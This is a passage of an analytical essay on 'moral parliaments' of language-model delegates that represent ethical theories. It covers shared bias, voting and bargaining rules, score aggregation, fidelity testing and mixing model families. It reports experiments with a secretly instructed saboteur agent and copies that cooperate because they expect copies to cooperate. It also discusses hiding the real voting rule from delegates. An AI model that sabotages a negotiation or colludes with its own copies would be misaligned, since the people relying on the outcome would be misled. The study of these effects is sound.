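Adding delegates makes the outcome more certain, whether or not it is right. If the separate errors are normally distributed and independent across options, the worse option wins about 31% of the time without the shared bias and 77% with it when each theory has one delegate. In a chamber of 100 delegates who each err separately, the worse option wins 0.2% of the time without the bias and almost always with it.

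If the delegates' biases differ, the total includes their credence-weighted average. A mistake that affects only one theory with 10% credence, as the one about clams did, changes the total by a tenth of its size. Varying the credences doesn't by itself reduce a bias that all the delegates share. *Accounting for Context* gives each action its own set of credences, but each set sums to 1, so the total still includes all of that bias.

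Rescaling, a common adjustment, can make the bias worse. To keep a theory from gaining influence through larger numbers, a designer can rescale its scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. For example, a theory might score two options 0.51 and 0.50. If the base model's bias lowers the first score by 0.1, the scores become 0.41 and 0.50, and rescaling turns them into 0 and 1. Together, the bias and the rescaling have changed a slight preference for the first option into the strongest possible preference for the second.

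The Automated Parliament's safeguard against drifting delegates has a similar weakness. Ouwerx and colleagues withhold the bonus for a winning answer unless the delegate's own evaluator scores it above a threshold. If that evaluator comes from the same base model and shares the modifier's bias, it may approve an answer that the theory rejects. For example, an answer that deserves 0.45 would score 0.55 with a bias of 0.1 in its favour, and so clear a threshold of 0.5.

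### What a ballot protects

A ballot records only which option a delegate prefers, so a bias changes a vote only if it exceeds the gap between the delegate's top two scores. In the ventilator example, the utilitarian and the virtue ethicist prefer moving the ventilators by 0.4 and 0.3. The bias of 0.1 changes neither vote, and moving them still wins by 70 seats to 30. A bias large enough to reverse a preference would do more damage, because all the seats of a theory switch at once when its delegates share that preference.

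However, voting ignores strength of preference, which a minority theory may depend on. Suppose a theory with 70 seats slightly prefers option X, scoring it 0.6 against 0.5 for Y, while a theory with 30 seats strongly prefers Y. The next table shows what happens, without bargaining, as the minority's delegates drift.

| Minority's scores for X and Y | Weighted scores | Plurality | Proportional chances |
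|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: 0.1 and 0.8 | Y wins, 0.59 to 0.45 | X wins, 70 to 30 | Y has a 30% chance |
| Softened: 0.4 and 0.6 | X wins, 0.54 to 0.53 | X wins, 70 to 30 | Y has a 30% chance |
| Reversed: 0.6 and 0.5 | X wins, 0.60 to 0.50 | X wins, 100 to 0 | Y has no chance |

Proportional chances voting best protects the minority when its delegates understate how strongly it prefers Y, because Y keeps the same chance as long as they still rank it first. Weighted scoring gives the minority more influence if its delegates report its objection faithfully, but that advantage disappears as soon as they understate it. None of the three rules helps once the delegates have reversed their ranking.

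When delegates can bargain, softening harms the minority theory under either voting rule. If that theory's delegate sees little difference between X and Y, it will trade its votes to the majority for less than the theory justifies.

### Compromise or shared default at Kira's dinner

If the base model leans towards plant-based food in every role, all 100 of Kira's delegates may vote for the lentil curry without conceding anything, and their arguments could read just like arguments for a real compromise.

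Kira enjoys the curry least of the three dishes, and under Human Welfare nothing else about the dinner matters much. That theory therefore ranks the curry below every other result, including any lottery that gives the pie or the linguine a chance. Its 40 delegates have no reason to vote for the curry unless they get something in return on another motion, and the other 60 can elect it without them. If dinner is the only motion, a 60 to 40 vote for the curry is compatible with every delegate faithfully representing their theory, but a unanimous vote suggests that the Human Welfare delegates have abandoned theirs.

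When the delegates have other issues to decide, the transcript of a real bargain should show what a side receives for conceding. The Human Welfare delegates should open by asking for the pie, acknowledge that the curry is worse for Kira, and demand support on something their theory values more, such as a donation to a hospital, in return for giving up the pie. A later vote should show that they received that support. An offer of more vegetarian dinners would be worth nothing to them, so a delegate that accepted it would seem to have been persuaded rather than to have bargained.

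Fluent haggling is weaker evidence because language models can imitate negotiations, and a model that has seen Newberry and Ord's report may also reproduce its expected winning dish. The agents that Batra and colleagues studied had often settled on a new answer before writing their reasons for it. An observer can learn more from whether each side gave up something its theory values than from how reluctant it sounded.

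Delegates also need memory to make deals across motions. If a developer starts a fresh set of delegates for every decision, a delegate that makes a concession in return for a later vote cannot collect that vote.

### Can the voting rule stay secret?

The original proposal also has delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the most popular option wins. Delegates who remember past results could work this out. Under a real lottery, options with 60% of the ballots would win ten times in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

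Even delegates with no memory may know the trick from pretraining, and if one copy recognises it, others probably will too. A bloc with 51 seats could then stop negotiating.

A developer could tell the delegates about the lottery and then actually hold it. This requires no deception, but the parliament must occasionally accept an unpopular result. The developer could instead put several motions to the delegates in one session and announce the results only at the end, so that they could trade votes without learning how earlier lotteries turned out. Newberry and Ord note that broader decisions leave more room for compromise but are harder to work through. In the longer session, a model could still use anything it had read about the rule, so actually holding the lottery is safer where the incentive to bargain matters.

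### Bargaining between copies of one model

In experiments, how readily copies of one model reach agreement depends heavily on the model. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five copies negotiated project terms such as budget, location and compensation. Each had a private score for every possible term and a minimum total that it should accept. A proposal needed four of the five votes to pass. One copy had secret orders to prevent any deal, but every game contained a deal acceptable to the other four. The table gives results from before the team added a system for tracking trust.

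| Model | Games ending in a deal | Share of deals below a party's own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

In two thirds of the deals made by GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning, which otherwise looks like the best negotiator, some party accepted less than it would have had by walking away. The saboteur's minimum was higher than any possible score, so if the count includes saboteurs, part of that figure may come from saboteurs who accepted a deal. Gemini and Grok with reasoning, by contrast, often rejected deals that were good enough. Before bargaining starts, a parliament should therefore record what each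 delegate could accept, because a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether delegates reached good compromises or accepted too little.

Copies can also find trades that benefit both sides. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), pairs of copies negotiated a job offer in an exercise adapted from a business-school course. Each side again had private scores. Copies of GPT-5 achieved an average of 96% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of business students, 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A planning aid that prompted each copy to infer what the other side wanted raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86%. These results somewhat overstate how well models negotiate, because the study first excluded models that failed to reach a valid deal in the same exercise.

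Sharing a model seems to make little difference to how hard the sides bargain. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller against a copy of itself and 0.513 against another model. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of much weaker models, found that most models reached agreement less often with copies than with other models. Even when both sides wanted exactly the same thing, copies of Claude 2 that agreed on a deal got only 61% of the available payoff, because they compromised when they didn't need to.

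Delegates' beliefs about one another may matter more than whether they are copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Almost all the models defected when they knew nothing about the other player. When told how similar the other player was to them, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every similarity level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above 90%.

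Delegates who know they are copies might likewise concede because they expect the others to concede too. This could help a parliament compromise, but the reasoning applies poorly there. Both players in the dilemma face the same choice with the same payoffs, but a Kantian delegate and a utilitarian one give up different things when they concede. Cooperation in Kundu's experiments also became much harder with more than two players.

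Delegates can also agree because of how the options are laid out. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of different models had to choose the same evening out, with one preferring the opera and the other football. Eleven of 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, whichever model wanted it. The opera was listed first, so the models may have favoured the first option or the player in the first seat. A moral parliament whose delegates had either habit would produce agreements that reflect neither a compromise nor a moral leaning.

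All these experiments give the agents their preferences as points or payoffs. A moral delegate has to work out how bad a broken promise or a clam's death is under its theory, and a shared bias can enter at that stage. If the copies get these scores wrong but bargain well, they will reach an efficient deal between misrepresented theories.

### Combining several models' moral scores

A parliament could replace bargaining with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable delegates. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for moral judgments. Several models read summaries of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas and rated from 0 to 1 how acceptable an act was under each of five moral outlooks, including deontology and utilitarianism.

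The method supposes that each act is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model's scores cluster around one average for acceptable acts and another for unacceptable ones. If p is the prior probability that an act is acceptable, and f₁(aₘ) and f₀(aₘ) are the likelihoods of model m's score in the two cases, then the consensus probability is

γ = p∏f₁(aₘ) / (p∏f₁(aₘ) + (1 − p)∏f₀(aₘ)),

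where each product runs over all the models. The method then uses these probabilities to re-estimate every model's averages and spread, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. A model whose scores separate the two kinds of act sharply has more influence.

This formula counts each score as independent evidence, as a delegate does when it multiplies its odds with every message it reads. Under Yuan and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4o-mini, a score of 0.65 from that model multiplies the odds that an act is acceptable by about 4.3, which raises a 50% probability to 81%. If four copies all gave 0.65 and the method counted them as separate models with the same estimates, the consensus would be 99.7%, even though the extra copies added no new evidence.

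The method also has no independent set of correct answers, so it measures a model's reliability by how well the model fits the consensus it helped to form. Three copies with a shared bias would look reliable, and an independent model that disagreed with them would lose influence. Yuan and colleagues also retrain the outlier's internal representation of words such as "deontology" to bring it closer to the consensus. This raised Llama-2-13B's agreement with the consensus on deontology from 37.7 to 59.0 on a scale of 100. If the consensus were wrong, this retraining would spread the error to the one model that had avoided it.

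Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for a coherent reference rather than moral truth. By that standard, a leaning the delegates share is part of the result. But people using a parliament still need to know whether a score for deontology reflects that theory or the shared leaning.

The paper's robustness test doesn't address shared bias. It added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, and the paper's method gave that model little weight, while a plain average did not. Random answers are independent noise, which the method is built to handle. The paper also tried a panel of four Llama models, which agreed so little that retraining one of them made its fit worse. Models from one developer can therefore disagree, but these four came from different training runs and were not copies of one model.

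Newer methods drop the assumption that models judge independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives each pair of models its own tendency to agree, and *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors that affect all the models, such as a preference for long answers. These corrections can make a panel's confidence more realistic, but Kohli's more sophisticated voting methods recovered little of what nine judges had lost to shared errors.

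If all the delegates share a bias b, no method that uses only their scores can recover the theories' true scores. Adding 0.1 to each theory's true score for an option and subtracting 0.1 from b leaves every observed score unchanged. The option may be acceptable under all the theories, or the base model may just be biased toward it. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, considers both kinds of explanation and updates their probabilities as new judgments arrive, but more judgments from the same copies would fit both equally well.

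Yuan and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.55 between the consensus scores for deontology and utilitarianism, the lowest of any pair of outlooks. They attribute the low correlation to the tension between the two theories. Some of the remaining similarity is surely justified, since both theories condemn plenty of the same behaviour. The rest could arise because the models' default verdict influences both scores.

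## Testing a parliament for dependence and making it less dependent

A builder can't tell from a panel's scores alone how much they reflect the delegates' theories and how much they reflect a leaning the delegates share. The builder also needs to know what each theory implies about a set of cases, according to people who know the theory, and how the model answers the same cases when it is not assigned a theory. With both, the builder can test a parliament before anyone relies on it, without access to the model's weights.

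### Cases that divide the theories

Most test cases should be ones where the theories give opposite answers, because theories that rarely conflict leave little room for excess agreement. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 680 ambiguous dilemmas that *MoralReason* also used. They had a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act.

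Each dilemma came in two wordings. In one version of a dilemma about a badly injured deer, a friend is waiting for permission to kill it. In the other, the friend will kill it unless someone stops him. A persona that answers "no" both times, neither giving permission nor stopping the friend, favours doing nothing over either outcome. Lee and colleagues kept a dilemma only if one persona favoured the same outcome in both wordings and another favoured the opposite outcome in both, which left 218 of 657 usable dilemmas.

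A builder should copy the double wording but shouldn't let a model choose the cases. Choosing dilemmas on which one model's personas disagree selects cases where the role instructions already change the verdict. It leaves out dilemmas on which the theories conflict but every persona gives the default verdict, and those cases are the most important for the test. Lee and colleagues state that their panel doesn't define the right answers.

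The wording matters most on the kind of case a builder wants. Eight models with no persona chose inaction in both wordings of about 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with 12% of a random sample of the rest. Individual models ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. GPT-4o-mini favoured opposite outcomes in the two wordings of 47% of the selected dilemmas, so a builder who recorded its default verdict from one wording would often get the opposite verdict from the other.

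### Who decides what a theory implies

A fidelity test is only as good as its reference answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, points out that the field has no shared dataset linking moral theories to principles or rules. Researchers therefore construct new norms for each benchmark, which makes results hard to compare. *MoralReason*, for example, took short definitions of its three theories from a Brown University framework for ethical decisions and left Claude to work out the rest. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which examines whether a model applies an ethical stance coherently when the wording of a dilemma changes, associates utilitarianism with "cold reasoning" and virtue ethics more closely with emotional reasoning. An Aristotelian could object that practical wisdom, a way of reasoning well, is itself a virtue.

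Specialists are a better authority than a model or a one-line definition, but they disagree too. Kant argued that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, and many later Kantians reject that conclusion. What Kantianism implies about the case therefore depends on the version. The person whose credences fill the seats should choose the version, since they know which view they find plausible. Kira did this when she divided her credence among three kinds of utilitarianism. The specialists should then apply the version she has written down.

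The specialists should reason from the theory to the verdict. *MoralReason* rejects the reverse approach of starting from an act and finding the theory that best justifies it. That choice is right, because a resourceful ethicist can find a Kantian defence of many acts. The specialists also need labels besides "required" and "forbidden", since a theory may permit both options or give no definite verdict.

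Three specialists per theory could label each case separately, without seeing any model's answers. Cases on which they disagree should go in a separate set, because a delegate can't misrepresent a theory that has no settled verdict. The specialists' agreement rate also limits what the test can show. If they agree with one another on 85% of cases, a delegate that agrees with them on 85% is doing about as well as they are. Labeling 100 cases for two theories would require 600 labels, or 100 hours of specialist time at ten minutes a label.

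### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder has a Kantian delegate and a utilitarian delegate built from the same base model. The specialists have supplied 80 yes-or-no cases on which the two theories give opposite answers and 20 on which they agree.

The builder first gives the model every case ten times in each wording, with the parliament's usual instructions but no theory, and records its most frequent verdict as the default. The default matches the utilitarian answer in 48 of the 80 divisive cases and the Kantian answer in the other 32. Each delegate then states privately what its theory requires, again ten times in each wording.

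Next, the delegates discuss the cases, and the builder asks them again what their theories require. The builder has to ask this separately from the vote, because a delegate may have traded its vote. The builder also runs a reflection control.

| 80 divisive cases | Private verdicts | After reconsidering alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian delegate's fidelity | 64 (80%) | 62 (78%) | 50 (63%) |
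| Utilitarian delegate's fidelity | 72 (90%) | 71 (89%) | 69 (86%) |
| Cases on which the delegates agree | 24 (30%) | 27 (34%) | 41 (51%) |
| Departures that match the default verdict | 21 of 24 | 23 of 27 | 38 of 41 |

The theories never agree on these cases, so every agreement between the delegates is excess agreement. Excess agreement rises from 30 percentage points before discussion to 51 after it, an increase of 17 agreements. Three of those 17 also appear when the delegates reconsider alone, so the builder can attribute the other 14 to discussion.

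The last row needs a baseline because some departures would match the default by chance. The default opposes the Kantian answer in 60% of the cases and the utilitarian answer in 40%. If the 16 Kantian and eight utilitarian departures in the private verdicts were unrelated to the default, about 13 of the 24 should match it, but 21 do. Looking at each delegate separately is more informative. The Kantian leaves its theory in 14 of the 48 cases where the default opposes it (29%), but in only two of the 32 where the default supports it (6%). A delegate that just found Kant difficult would have made mistakes at similar rates in both groups, unless the cases in one group were harder.

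If each theory holds half the seats and the delegates vote by these verdicts, the Kantian answer receives 45% of the votes on average before discussion and 38% after it. Eighty cases are enough to detect losses of that size but not small ones, because a fidelity of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points.

Measuring fidelity on the 20 cases where the theories agree can reveal a reluctance that both delegates share, as in the police officer example. Excess agreement would not show this reluctance.

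A builder can also check the delegates' reasons. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, score each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it applies the assigned theory and again for how well it applies the rival. The selectivity of an instruction is then

selectivity = rise in the assigned theory's score − rise in the rival theory's score,

compared with the same model's answer under a neutral instruction. An instruction that only made a model sound more philosophical would raise both scores and have a selectivity near zero. In three small open models, instructions to reason as a Kantian or a utilitarian had a selectivity between 0.75 and 1. Role instructions can evidently produce distinct reasons. But like *MoReBench*, Xu and Sun score the reasons and not the verdict, so selectivity can't replace fidelity.

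### Changing one delegate's base model

Finally, the builder gives one delegate a base model from another developer, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the parliament's decisions change. To continue the invented example, suppose a virtue ethicist holds the deciding seats in the full parliament. Running the original parliament a second time changes the winning option in five of the 80 cases because of noise in the procedure. Moving the Kantian delegate to the new model changes it in 17. About 12 decisions therefore depended on the Kantian delegate's base model.

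The specialists' labels can help settle whether the new decisions are better. If the new delegate's fidelity is higher, the old base model was limiting how well the delegate represented Kantianism. Lower fidelity may just mean that the new model is worse at applying Kant's theory. The builder should repeat the swap for each delegate, since a base model that applies Kant's theory poorly may still apply utilitarianism well.

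If swapping the base model doesn't change the parliament's decisions, the decisions may follow from the delegates' theories, or the two models may lean the same way. Without labels, a builder could easily mistake a shared lean for robustness.

### Private ballots

The easiest remedy is to have every delegate commit to a verdict before reading any others. A secret ballot after discussion is not a substitute. When Keshmirian and colleagues asked for private ratings, their prompt still contained the entire discussion and a reminder that its goal had been consensus. In the turn-taking format that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, a debate ends as soon as the second speaker agrees with the first, so the transcript may not show that a delegate would have dissented.

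An early ballot may also make a delegate harder to sway. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer on an opinion question. For Qwen3.8-27B, this probability rose from 46% when the model had seen only the question to 93% when its own answer was also in the prompt. For Inkling, it rose from 78% to 99%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer at all.

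The same effect would also keep a delegate committed to a mistake, so the ballot should record reasons that others can challenge. Private voting also does not remove a leaning the delegates had from the start. In the invented example, the two delegates have 30 points of excess agreement before either has read anything the other wrote.

### Protecting minority answers

On factual questions, a lone dissenter is right often enough to deserve attention. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions from science, mathematics and common-sense tests. The models ended split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

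He and colleagues trained a program to decide when to overrule the majority. The program is a set of decision trees, not a language model, and uses 22 features of the debate, including whether the dissenter kept its position throughout, how many endorsements each side's reasoning received, and whether anyone switched sides without giving a substantive reason. It reversed 48 majority verdicts, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, corrected more wrong majorities (70) but also overturned 94 right ones, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. He and colleagues suggest that the judge has the same blind spots as the debaters.

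The gain is modest and probably somewhat overstated. The team chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests and measured the gain on the same predictions it had used to choose them. The best single threshold for all six gave a gain of only 1.08 points. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but the program still gained 1.43 points without them.

A larger limitation, as with discussion, is that at least one participant must already have the right answer. The majority was wrong on 25.7% of all the questions, but the dissenter was right on only 10.0%, so no rule for choosing between the two sides could have fixed about three fifths of the majority's errors. Copies of one model would probably produce even fewer correct dissenters.

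A parliament also needs a different kind of protection, one that covers the minority delegates' account of their own theory. Overruling the majority on their behalf would give the theory more power than its credence justifies, since a theory with 10% credence is supposed to lose most votes it doesn't bargain for. A builder could train a similar program on the specialists' labels to flag delegates that abandon a correct account without a good reason. The training would require those labels, and a program trained on medical cases might miss the signs in a debate about animal welfare.

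### Delegates from different model families

Using several developers' models is the most obvious way to make delegates less alike. Qian compared three kinds of committee on 50 questions about political and social issues, taken from international opinion surveys. One kind used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. Another used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and the last used Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Some replies came with instructions to be friendly or hostile, where "hostile" meant testing the other member's position and not agreeing without a substantive reason. These are the results for debates between two members:

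| | Copies of one model | One family | Three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in strong agreement, no tone instruction | 87.3% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Replies leaning towards disagreement, hostile instruction | 12.0% | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Turns in which a member changed its answer | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

Mixing model families made members much more likely to disagree when told to be critical, but hardly affected how often they changed their answers. Even when Qian secretly ordered one member of a mixed committee to oppose its partner, the partner changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order.

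This steadiness is partly desirable in moral delegates, because a delegate that hears more objections and keeps its position still represents its theory. However, the study measured how members reacted to one another and did not test whether their first answers contained the same mistake. Two thirds of the ordinary replies in mixed committees expressed strong agreement, so members from different families often started close together. None of the members had a theory to represent, and different questions or models could give different results.

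The effect on collective bias is clearer in Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. Okawa adapts a model from physics that originally described how atoms in a magnet align. For a choice between two options with no right answer, let m be the group's average position, from −1 if everyone picks one option to 1 if everyone picks the other. In simplified form, it changes from round to round as

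m(t + 1) = tanh((λz·m(t) + b)/T),

where z is the number of other agents each agent reads, λ is its conformity, b is the bias towards one option that all the agents share, and T is the randomness of their answers. When λz/T is well above 1, discussion turns a slight bias into near-unanimity. With T = 1 and b = 0.05, for example, a group with λz = 2 that begins at m = 0.05 (a split of about 52 to 48) reaches 0.94 (97 to 3) after five more rounds. With λz = 0.5, it settles near 0.1.

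Okawa tested groups of three agents while varying how strongly they favoured one option. Groups of copies of the same model ended with average positions between −0.7 and 0.5. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2, so mixing weakened the collective bias without removing it. Part of the improvement comes from averaging. If one model leans left and another right, their average lies in between even if they never communicate. Averaging can't help when all the models lean the same way. Kohli's nine judges from seven families were worth only about two independent votes.

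The equation also suggests easier changes for a panel of copies, such as making their answers more random or giving each delegate fewer messages to read. In Okawa's experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that chose investments together soon agreed on portfolios heavy in American shares when their answers had little randomness, and were less prone to do so when their answers had more. Combining agents with different amounts of randomness also reduced the bias. But these changes affect the amplification, not b. They also have drawbacks in a parliament, because a delegate that votes partly at random is less faithful, and one that reads fewer messages may miss a good correction.

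Qian draws a different lesson and recommends giving members different information, environments or tools instead of relying on different models. In one of the debates, a member changed its answer after the other pointed out how people usually interpret the survey question, which the first member had not considered. Members with the same prompt and knowledge seldom have anything so useful to tell each other. In a parliament, one delegate's reading might correct the shared mistake about clams.

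Qian leaves a direct test of this idea to future work. Using it in a parliament would also give whoever selects the reading considerable power over the verdicts. If the delegates rely on different facts, a builder can no longer tell whether they disagree about morals or about facts. One solution is to give each delegate its own sources but have the delegates share the relevant facts before the private ballot, so that only their theories differ from then on.

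### A separate copy for each theory

A builder can also train a copy of the base model for each theory, as *MoralReason* did. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on responses written to fit a consequentialist, Kantian or virtue-ethical constitution. Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests, such as one for advice on robbing a shop.

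The team then asked the copies whether they would endorse statements from a set of 360. The consequentialist copy endorsed more utilitarian statements and fewer deontological ones than the original model, and the Kantian copy did the reverse. Virtue ethics was a poor test because the original model already agreed with most of its statements. *MoralReason* had the same problem with virtue ethics.

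This method eases the worry that a utilitarian delegate must learn from examples of killing. All three theories condemn helping a shoplifter, so the copies learned different reasons for much the same refusals. This is also the method's main weakness for a parliament, because delegates that have all practised refusing may refuse together, and a delegate that says it believes in following moral rules may still not reach Kant's verdict on a hard case. One large model also wrote the training responses for every theory, so its misreadings could end up in all the copies.

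Each copy needs its own safety tests. When the training examples covered many kinds of harm, the virtue-ethical copy was the safest, and the consequentialist and Kantian copies were about as safe as each other. When they covered only harassment, the consequentialist copy was the safest on general requests. But it did worse than the other two on requests for misinformation, which the team had left out of some copies' training. A builder should also check for narrowing, which earlier studies of character training found on personality questionnaires.

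Instead of retraining a model, a builder could try activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal activity while it writes. Xu and Sun built a Kantian vector and a utilitarian one, which had nearly the same effect. Each raised or lowered both theories' scores together, and some pairs of answers were identical word for word. The vectors mostly encoded a general request to apply some ethical framework. A builder who compared a steered delegate only with an unsteered one would see a clear change and could easily mistake it for a conversion to Kantianism.

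### Human delegates and reviewers

People can supply judgments that don't come from the base model. In Kohli's data, people's labels were much less correlated than the models'. A human Kantian would also have personal biases, but those would be less likely to match the utilitarian delegate's.

Human delegates are practical for a hospital that faces a few hard decisions a year, but not for an AI agent that makes thousands of choices a day. Reviewers have less work because they can check a sample of verdicts. It makes sense for them to concentrate on unanimous verdicts, since no delegate has objected to those. If one in ten unanimous verdicts conflicts with a theory, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that does.

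A reviewer should write down what the theory implies before reading the delegate's argument. Krügel and others (2023), whom Xu and Sun cite, found that moral advice from a language model shifts its readers' judgments, so a reviewer who reads the argument first may make a judgment that is correlated with the delegates'. *MoralReason* also cites research in which people used models' moral judgments to lessen their own sense of responsibility. An institution that has a person sign the parliament's verdict may get less scrutiny from that person than it expects.

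### The case for one base model

The main advantage of keeping a single base model is that it gives the theories advocates of similar ability. In a mixed chamber, Kantianism might get the weaker reasoner, or the one that gives way more easily. Okawa's estimates of conformity on a task involving gender stereotypes were highest for DeepSeek and below zero for the GPT models. If a DeepSeek model spoke for Kant and a GPT model for utilitarianism, Kantianism could lose votes for reasons unrelated to credence or argument. The rates of inaction that Lee and colleagues found, from 6% to 55%, would likewise give each theory a different bias. A single model may still understand one theory better than another, but a builder can at least compare the delegates without also comparing networks.

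A parliament built from one model also costs less, because the builder pays for one model, measures one default verdict and runs one set of safety tests. When a developer updates one model in a mixed parliament, the balance between the theories may shift, and the builder has to test the whole parliament again. A hospital or public body may also have approved only one model for confidential cases.

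One base model is often enough when the aim is to lay out arguments rather than count votes. Xu and Sun's results suggest that a short instruction can make even a small model give clearly Kantian or utilitarian reasons. A hospital committee could use those reasons to find objections it had overlooked and then decide for itself. It would still need to watch for arguments that the base model omits in every role.

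A builder can also keep one base model for everyday decisions and use a second developer's model only for the swap test. This keeps the delegates evenly matched and still shows the builder which decisions depend on the base model.
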